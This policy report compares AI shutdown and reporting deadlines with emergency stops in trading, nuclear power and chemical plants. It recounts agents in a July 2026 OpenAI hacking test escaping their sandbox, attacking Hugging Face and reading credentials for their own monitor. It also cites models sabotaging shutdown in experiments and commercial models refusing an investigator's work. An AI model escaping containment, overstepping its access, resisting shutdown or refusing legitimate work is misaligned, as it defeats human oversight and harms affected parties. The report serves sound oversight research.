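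Time limits for halting an AI system cover different steps, and people often confuse them. The 90 minutes that the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026 covered both making the decision and carrying it out, while the deadlines in the AI Kill Switch Act mainly concern review. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to deal with a serious alert about one of its models, but Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that this time is for checking the alert. OpenAI has not published how long it takes to stop an agent after an alert.

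### What the laws time

AI laws mostly set deadlines for reporting an incident, not for halting the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The figures in the table are maximums. California's deadlines come from the text of SB 53 on the legal site CounselStack.

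| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Most serious incidents | 15 days | Awareness of the incident |
| | Death | 10 days | Awareness of the incident |
| | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the incident |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
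| | Death | 10 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery |
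| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Establishing the incident, or good reason to believe it happened |

The code of practice is voluntary and covers the most capable models. The AI Act only requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code.

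All these deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of a problem, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes the limit as 15 days from the incident, but the statute counts from discovery. For an incident that goes unnoticed for seven months, as one of Anthropic's did, the two readings give deadlines seven months apart.

Under Article 73, the reporting deadline can also run from when the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident. On a literal reading, if an employer waits ten days to tell the vendor, the vendor has only five days left to report the incident. According to the law firm Freshfields, draft EU guidance passes the vendor's reporting duties to the deployer if the vendor does not answer within 24 hours.

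The closest thing to a deadline for halting a system is the authority's deadline for taking appropriate measures, which is seven days after it receives the report. A system could therefore lawfully run for 22 days after its provider learned of a serious incident before the authority had to act. The deployer's duty to suspend a risky system, in Article 26(5), has no deadline. Neither does the Commission's power, which it has had since 2 August 2026, to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53 sets no deadline for a halt either. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down.

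Long reporting deadlines are defensible, because a report written in the first hour would contain little information, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. But a company can meet every deadline in the table while the system continues to cause harm.

### How many actions a delay allows

A simple model connects response time with harm:

harmful actions before the halt = actions per second × (detection + decision + execution, in seconds)

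The retailer's faulty agent deleted two customer records a second. At that rate, it would delete 120 records if the response took 60 seconds and 10,800 if it took 90 minutes.

The operator can also turn the formula around and start from the loss it could put up with:

longest acceptable response time = acceptable number of harmful actions ÷ actions per second

Suppose an alert takes one minute to reach the technician, who needs ten minutes to understand it and one minute to revoke the agent's password. A manual halt then takes at least 12 minutes, so any system that must be stopped sooner needs an automatic stop. The acceptable losses below are invented.

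| System | Speed | Acceptable loss | Longest response time | What can stop it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-merging agent | 2 deletions a second | 500 records | About 4 minutes | Software |
| Refund agent | 1 refund every 2 minutes | 10 wrong refunds | 20 minutes | A person on duty |
| Hiring system | 300 applications a day | 50 wrong rejections | 4 hours | A person on call |

The requirement depends on staffing as well as on the system. If a retailer has nobody on duty at night and needs 40 minutes to wake someone, its refund agent also needs an automatic stop during those hours or should not run then.

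Slowing the agent is another solution. If the duplicate-merging agent could delete at most 40 records a minute, it would delete no more than 480 in the 12 minutes a technician needed to stop it, which is within the limit. The job would take three times as long, but that is often acceptable when it runs overnight.

The model treats all actions as equal, but some are much worse than others. If an agent can transfer €1 million in a single payment, the money may be gone before anyone can respond. No response time is short enough for an action like that, so a person has to approve it beforehand.

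### The cost of false alarms

An automatic stop also acts on alarms that turn out to be false. As with any halt on weak evidence, the operator has to weigh the cost of a needless stop against the harm it could prevent, which here is whatever the system would do while a person checked the alarm. An automatic stop is better than waiting for a person if:

chance the alarm is real > cost of a false stop ÷ (cost of a false stop + harm during the check)

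The duplicate-merging agent could delete 1,440 records during a 12-minute check. Restoring them at €1 each would cost €1,440. If an automatic stop ended the job for the night and a false alarm cost €400, stopping would be worthwhile only if at least 22% of alarms were real. If the software instead paused the agent until the technician had checked, a false alarm might cost €10 in lost time, and pausing would be worthwhile even if only 0.7% of alarms were real.

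Real alarms can easily be that rare. Suppose a vendor monitors 10,000 agent runs a day and one goes wrong. If the monitor catches that run but also flags 1% of the others, about 100 of the day's 101 alarms are false. By the calculation above, pausing is still just worthwhile, but stopping for the night is not. However, 101 checks of 12 minutes each take about 20 hours of work a day, and staff who have already released 60 harmless runs that day may release the dangerous one out of habit.

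An automatic pause needs a narrow trigger. For instance, if the duplicate-merging agent normally makes about 50 deletions a night, it could pause after 200. At two deletions a second, the pause would come after 100 seconds. An attacker who knew the trigger could set it off to disrupt the business, which is a reason to keep the exact limit confidential. Where a pause is itself dangerous, as with the agent that screens a bank's payments for fraud, the fallback must also start automatically.

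### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, some of the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had set up, and 700 of them joined the attack. The timeline below, in UTC, combines METR's findings with the two companies' accounts.

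| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and the people on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software store and takes the store offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
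| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems. |
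| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to separate real warnings from false alarms, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, more than 57 hours after the first confirmed leak from the company's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, says that several security tools had raised signals but nothing combined them into one urgent alert while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, on any day of the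 week.

The agents were much slower than two actions a second. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds. At that rate, a response within an hour of the first leak would have allowed about 320 actions. The actual response allowed roughly 11,000, assuming the actions were spread evenly over each day. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the attack's 17,600 actions failed, so the count overstates the damage. But late on 11 July the agents used a single stolen credential to gain administrator access to several groups of servers, so a halt that afternoon would have prevented a much larger share of the harm than of the actions.

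It isn't entirely clear who stopped the attack. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, but the eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that point, but it did not establish the cause. If OpenAI's systems ended those runs, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that this was interrupting an attack.

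The lockout also shows why a halt needs confirmation. When their stolen passwords stopped working, some agents did not conclude that they had been stopped. One attributed the error to an overloaded service and decided to wait, and another considered creating a new password. Revoking their access stopped them from acting at Hugging Face, but they kept running on OpenAI's servers.

### Why OpenAI found out so late

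OpenAI dates the connection to 20 July, seven days after Hugging Face shut the agents out and four days after it disclosed the intrusion. Perez's figure of four days therefore matches only the time since the disclosure.

One reason for the delay is that each company held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's records contained the address of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI's contained passwords stolen from Hugging Face. When the companies first spoke, on 17 July, OpenAI was asking questions as a possible victim. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and did not indicate that Hugging Face was involved. OpenAI's staff found the passwords only when they examined files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords, and recognised both the server address and the account on the outside service.

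OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. In late May, a team there had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers responsible for incidents did not know how significant this was when they dealt with the software store in early July. On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and staff found the cause, but the people on call decided to let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. METR did not investigate how OpenAI handled the alerts, so this part rests on the company's own account.

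If all the reporting rules had applied to this incident, with deadlines counted from 20 July, reports would have been due by 23 July in New York, 25 July under the European code and 4 August in California. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week before 20 July. It is unsettled whether the European rules cover the incident, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never put on the market.

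On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Agents must therefore have no access to the automatic stop or the monitoring that triggers it.

Confirming that the shutdown was complete took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything running on that family of models. On 29 July they found another copy, with little traffic, and shut it down too.

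Hugging Face needed to understand the attack as well as stop it. Its AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a job that would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first had refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. Anyone who plans to investigate incidents with AI should therefore check in advance that the model will not refuse.

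### OpenAI's plans for automatic shutdown

House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 31 July that the company had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. OpenAI answered similar questions from two other House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, on 2 September. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". In the letter, as quoted by Goryachev, OpenAI said its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

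For now, people decide whether to halt a system. OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning and actions and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule rightly allows a test to continue after an alert only if somebody can show that the alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought a halt was necessary. On 19 July a pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

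Together, however, the two half-hours allow up to an hour before a pause, plus the time it takes to notice the activity and carry out the pause. At their pace on 11 July, the agents would take about 320 actions in that hour. An agent deleting two records a second would delete 7,200. The rule is adequate for slow attacks like this one, but it would be far too slow for many ordinary business agents. It covers OpenAI's own research and internal use, so the retailer could not rely on it.

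OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond in time. This seems the most useful of its plans because, unlike full automation, it needs no machine judgement about how severe an incident is. OpenAI has not published the conditions that would trigger full automation. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved these monitors since the incident, knowing what they should find. A page alone would also not have been enough, given what the staff on call decided in June.

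Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not give the representatives the incident logs. Casar called the company's unwillingness to share information "deeply concerning" and asked for full answers by 15 September.

### Seconds and minutes for driverless cars

California's rules for driverless cars come much closer to setting a time limit on the response itself. Regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026 require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. AB 1777, a 2024 state law whose requirements took effect in July 2026, allows an emergency official to send a company an electronic message marking out an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

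Even these limits cover only part of the response time. Someone who answers the phone within 30 seconds may still need several minutes to move a car that is blocking a fire engine. The two-minute limit applies only until the company sends the instruction, and a car stuck in traffic may take longer to leave.

Neither the 30-second limit nor the two-minute limit could prevent a collision, because a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in 30 seconds and 1.3 kilometres in two minutes. The car therefore has to brake for pedestrians automatically, while people deal with what it cannot judge, such as where the fire service needs space.

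For AI agents, the most useful feature of these rules is that the time limit starts when an outsider contacts the company, whether or not the company has noticed the problem or agrees that there is one. Such a rule would help a bank that sees a retailer's agent sending the same refund repeatedly, though it would not have helped Hugging Face at first, because Hugging Face did not know whom to call.

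The exact figures don't suit every system, because two minutes is too long for an agent that deletes records and needlessly short for one that sorts job applications. A minimum standard could instead require each operator to calculate its own limit from the speed of its system and the loss it can accept, and then test whether it meets that limit. Goryachev suggests measuring how many minutes it takes to stop the agent after an alert in a real drill. The drill should take place at night or on a weekend, when the fewest people are on duty. It should start with the harmful action rather than the alert, so that it includes detection, which took the longest at Hugging Face.

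## Emergency stops in trading, nuclear power and chemical plants

Share traders, reactor operators and chemical companies run systems that can do great damage before a manager can be reached. Their regulators have settled many of the questions about emergency shutdown that AI laws leave open.

| | Share trading | Nuclear reactors | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | An order or position over a set limit, or a steep fall in the market | A measurement outside its set range | A measurement outside its set range, or an alarm |
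| Who needs no permission | Software, and staff with access to the firm's off switch | Automatic protection, and licensed operators | Automatic protection, and qualified operators |
| How fast it acts | Before the order leaves the firm, or within minutes by hand | Seconds, but cooling must continue for much longer | Seconds for a valve, often hours for a whole plant |
| What companies record | Every order, for three years or more | Calls to the regulator, and a review of the shutdown | Investigation reports, for five years |
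| Who allows the restart | The firm, or a timer for the whole market | The plant, or the regulator in serious cases | The plant, under written start-up procedures |

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

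In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter without retesting the old code.

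When the market opened on 1 August, each customer order that reached the eighth server set off a stream of small orders with nothing to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts but could not quickly tell where they came from.

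Knight seems to have spent most of the response time deciding how to respond rather than detecting the problem. It had no procedure for halting the router, and its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

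The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working automatic limit would have stopped the router almost at once, without anyone having to decide. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

In earlier reviews, Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the router itself failed. After another system traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed only the causes of that error. Its chief executive signed the annual certificate on risk controls five months before the router failed. Knight would probably have learned more from a drill in which someone had to disconnect the router than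 it did from the certificate.

### The rules on trading

Knight broke a rule that was already in force, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. These brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated, and they must review the controls every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). The controls act before an order leaves the firm, so the rule relies mainly on prevention, and it specifies no off switch.

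The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. This requirement, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied since January 2018. Compliance staff must have access to the function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can halt one without halting the rest.

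The regulation requires monitoring systems to generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. At its average pace, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds, and people would then have needed time to react. The regulation therefore also requires a system to disable itself after an algorithm has applied the same strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee switches it back on. This rule would suit the retailer's duplicate-merging agent well because it covers both the stop and the restart, and the stop works even when no one is awake.

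Kill functionality cancels only orders that have not yet been executed. After Knight's router stopped, the firm still had its unwanted positions and lost money closing them. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

Circuit breakers stop the whole market instead of one firm. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These pauses apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The halts are automatic, and after a pause the exchanges reopen with an auction. Regulators introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and the current version halted trading four times in March 2020.

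A market-wide circuit breaker would not have stopped Knight, because the firm was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, and the index barely moved that day. A regulator that watched only total AI incidents could similarly miss a single faulty agent. The timed restart is also a poor model for agents, because a fifteen-minute pause gives frightened investors time to think but does not repair a program.

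Trading firms must keep records for much longer than the six months the EU AI Act requires. American brokers keep order records for at least three years, and European high-frequency traders keep theirs for five. The SEC requires brokers that store records electronically to use either a format that nobody can overwrite or a system that records every change and who made it. But an order record is short and mostly numerical, while an agent's log may contain a customer's whole correspondence. These retention periods therefore support keeping an agent's metadata for years, but not necessarily its conversations.

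In 2012 the SEC also required the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail that follows each order from one firm to the next. This requirement shows that a regulator can impose the kind of shared case number that AI agents need when they work across several companies.

### How a reactor shuts down

A nuclear reactor's protection system continuously compares measurements such as power, pressure and water level with preset limits. Several independent sensors take each measurement, and the system typically shuts the reactor down when two of them show that a limit has been crossed, so one broken sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the current stops, whether because the system cuts it or because the power fails, the rods drop and end the chain reaction within a few seconds.

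After an emergency shutdown, a reactor still needs cooling to be safe because its fuel keeps producing heat. A reactor that generates 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off about 200 megawatts just after the control rods drop, more than 30 after an hour and about 15 after a day. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled the power supply for the cooling, and three cores melted. Logging and some other services must likewise keep running after an AI agent is halted, so they should not share a switch with the agent.

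Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand without asking their managers, and occasionally they have to. On 25 February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the protection system signalled a shutdown but the circuit breakers failed to open. An operator pressed the manual control about half a minute later. Investigators found that the breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards told plants to establish how each unplanned shutdown had happened before restarting. AI operators could make the same mistake if they check only that an agent stopped and not which control stopped it.

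### Acting first and reporting within the hour

A reactor's licence sets detailed conditions for running it, including technical specifications that limit what operators may do. Because nobody can foresee every emergency, federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a plant depart from those conditions in one. The departure must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and it is allowed only when no action within the licence conditions that would protect the public equally well is immediately apparent. At an operating plant, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, but the NRC does not have to.

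*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72, eCFR text as of July 2026) sets three deadlines for plants to call the NRC's operations centre.

| Deadline | Examples of what the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A departure from the technical specifications under 50.54(x), or a declared emergency |
| 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require, or an unplanned activation of the protection system while the chain reaction is running |
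| 8 hours | Serious damage to the plant's safety barriers, or a fault that could have prevented a safe shutdown |

For most of these events, the reporting deadline runs from when they occur, whereas under the AI laws it generally runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident. The stricter rule is reasonable for a control room with operators on duty day and night, but a company that discovers a problem after seven months cannot report it within an hour of its occurrence. The nuclear rule also covers late discoveries by requiring plants to report events that occurred up to three years before they were discovered.

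The four-hour notice is especially useful because a plant has to call even if the shutdown went perfectly and harmed nobody. AI reporting laws focus on incidents, so a halt that prevents one may leave no public record. The database that Perez studied has the same weakness. Requiring a record of every automatic halt would show how often the mechanism works and how many alarms are false.

While an event continues, nuclear plants must report to the NRC any worsening conditions, whether their countermeasures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". An AI company could easily adopt this last requirement. In July 2026, this requirement might have led Hugging Face to report an intrusion by an unidentified model, and OpenAI to report agents using a message board that its managers did not yet understand.

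According to NRC guidance, the commission requires immediate notices because it may have to act at once or may need accurate information to answer public concern. Some notices have not proved worth the effort. In October 2000 the NRC added an eight-hour deadline to the existing one-hour and four-hour deadlines. In 2024 NRC staff proposed dropping notices about events that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or reach the agency in other ways. NRC slides list six notices to eliminate, including the one about emergency cooling water entering the reactor, but keep the one-hour notice for departures under 50.54(x). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the commission also proposed a wider overhaul of its rules for existing and new reactors. An AI rule should start with a short list of notices, since the NRC has needed decades to find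 out which ones it can do without.

After a routine shutdown, a nuclear plant's own managers decide when to restart. But if the reactor has exceeded a safety limit, one of the few limits set to protect the barriers against a radioactive release, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must authorise the restart. The plant must also keep the record of its review until the NRC terminates its licence. The same division would work for AI. A retailer could restart its own refund agent after an ordinary fault, but restarting a model that had broken out of its test environment would need an outsider's approval.

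### Why a chemical plant cannot simply be switched off

Some chemical reactions give off heat, and the heat speeds them up. Suppose a reactor vessel is at 80 °C when its cooling stops, its contents start to warm by 1 °C a minute, and the reaction doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise. The first 10 degrees take about seven minutes, the next 10 less than four, and the next 10 less than two. In this simplified case, the temperature runs out of control within a quarter of an hour.

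If someone cuts the power to the whole plant, the cooling pump stops but the reaction continues, causing the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. It is safer to close the valve that feeds in fresh chemicals, keep the cooling and stirring running, and reduce the pressure once the reaction has slowed. Similarly, an operator who halts a group of AI agents should usually stop new tasks before stopping the agent that repairs half-finished ones.

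Perez describes protection as a series of layers. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic safety system closes valves when a measurement crosses its limit. Relief valves and physical containment come next. Each layer covers failures that the others may miss. In a common design, losing power or a signal moves the process towards the safe state.

Attackers can target the safety system itself. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. An AI agent's stop mechanism should therefore use accounts and, where possible, machines separate from the agent's.

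### What the US process safety rule requires

29 CFR 1910.119, the American rule on process safety, applies to plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Their written operating procedures must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators, to ensure that it is safe and timely. The procedures must also cover restarting after an emergency shutdown. Companies must certify every year that the procedures are current. If an incident caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, they must begin investigating it within 48 hours and keep the report for five years.

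Knight had nothing like this for its router. The retailer could fit most of it on a single page: the agent is paused if it deletes more than 200 records in a night, the technician on duty is responsible, and the index is restored before the agent restarts.

The person who notices the danger may not be the qualified operator. Perez points out that other American workers have only the right to refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. California went further for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Separating these powers makes sense where a mistaken stop is dangerous. Pausing a single AI agent is usually much safer than stopping a refinery unit, so the recommendation stage is better reserved for AI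 halts that could disrupt other services.

Authority to stop a process is of little use if staff misread the warning. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms sounded at 2:51 a.m. on 15 November 2014. Staff attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and four workers died in the release. OpenAI's new rule guards against this kind of mistake by requiring its staff to pause an activity after an alert unless they can show that the alert is false.

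Governments have different powers to stop a plant. In the United States, a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to 60 days if going to court first is impracticable. The EU's Seveso Directive requires governments to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. The 60-day order is a useful precedent for time limits on orders to withdraw an AI model.

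### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All three industries can measure what they are trying to control. An engineer can calculate the pressure at which a vessel will burst, and a broker can count its orders. No comparable measurement shows whether a hiring system has treated an applicant fairly. Limits on payments, deletions or messages would catch an agent that does too much, as Knight's router did, but not one that makes wrong decisions at a normal speed. To catch those decisions, operators still need people to review samples and a way for the people affected to complain.

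Nuclear regulators can trust operators with wide discretion because the operators have trained on simulators and passed the NRC's examinations. The retailer's night-shift technician has done neither, so the technician should not be allowed to improvise a repair while the agent is running. Knight's technicians knew their systems far better, yet their attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers. The technician can still have the authority to pause an agent, because pausing takes little skill.

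Reactors and chemical plants are also fenced, so the people who can reach the controls are mostly those who should, whereas a stop command to an AI agent may come from anywhere. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone should be able to report that an agent is causing harm, but the software has to verify who is ordering a halt before carrying it out. The United States has around a hundred power reactors, so the NRC can take a call about every unplanned shutdown. With millions of agents, most reports would have to go to the deployer or provider, and only serious ones to an authority.

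A reactor's control rods fall whatever the reactor is doing, but an AI model may not follow an instruction to allow shutdown. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the standing instructions that rank above a user's message. The results show that telling a model to accept a halt is a poor substitute for cutting off its access, but the test situations were artificial, so the rates do not show how often agents would resist in ordinary work.

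The rules in these industries mostly followed disasters, from which regulators learned what to measure and whom to put in charge. The 1976 chemical release at Seveso, Italy, led to the first European directive. The EU replaced that directive after the Bhopal disaster and amended the new one after an explosion in Toulouse. The Three Mile Island accident prompted the NRC's rule on immediate notices. But Knight's losses came more than a year after Rule 15c3-5 took effect, so a rule is not enough unless someone tests whether a firm can actually stop trading. Regulators can require a similar test for AI systems without waiting for a disaster, and they can revise the limits as incidents show which ones are wrong.

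## A draft baseline tested on four systems

AI rules cover logging better than halting, and hardly any set a time limit for a halt. In the table, "partial" means a framework covers only some cases or leaves out something essential. Rules on documents, incident reports or particular machines, such as California's rules for driverless cars, do not count.

| Framework | Logging | Log retention | Who may halt | How fast | Does it bind? |
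|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Yes, mostly from December 2027 |
| China | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | In part |
| South Korea | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Yes |
| California | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Yes |
| New York | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Singapore | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | No |
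| NIST | Partial | Absent | Present | Absent | No |
| AIUC-1 | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | Only on companies that want the certificate |

The European entry for speed is "partial" because a company has at most 15 working days to obey an authority's order to withdraw a system. For China, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that the national safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. These are ways to halt a system, but they don't establish who has the right to use them. None of the eight frameworks specifies how quickly a company must stop a faulty agent.

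### Existing short lists

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has the most practical list for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording on whose behalf it acts. It also recommends that organisations have procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline, require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and keep each approval request short enough for the approver to understand.

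IMDA leaves each organisation to decide who takes an agent offline. Its advice on limits, identity and approval sets no retention period or time limit. The May update added best practices and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). In a case study on OpenClaw that Bengio and colleagues cite, IMDA also recommends running the kill switch on infrastructure the agent cannot tamper with.

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a minimum set of 14 items for small and medium-sized companies, including a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner, a permission model, an audit trail, an incident process and a kill switch. Each agent would also have a one-page charter that includes its shutdown procedure, which is a realistic amount of paperwork for a firm without an AI department. But the list does not specify how long to keep the audit trail, who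 may use the kill switch or how often to test it. Koch and Wellbrock built the list from existing studies and frameworks, and they acknowledge it still needs testing in real companies.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, mainly concerns how models behave. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft's models would have to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and stop working when their authorisation expires. They must not hide traces of their actions from human auditors. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it cannot finish it without breaking the code.

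One test in the draft checks that a model told to stop a file transfer does not reverse the completed steps on its own, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). This is the right behaviour for an agent that may be faulty, because somebody else should do the repair. But the published examples are synthetic conversations, so a good score would be weak evidence that a model stops properly during real work.

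Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code binds Microsoft's own models but not the ones it hosts for others. Help Net Security's account of the control requirements does not mention a retention period, a deadline for a halt or a named person. A company that uses the models would have to settle those points itself.

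Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. The bill would have NIST write an American standard for AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), published by Gottheimer's office, the standard would cover how organisations should keep an inventory of their agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time and revoke their access at any moment.

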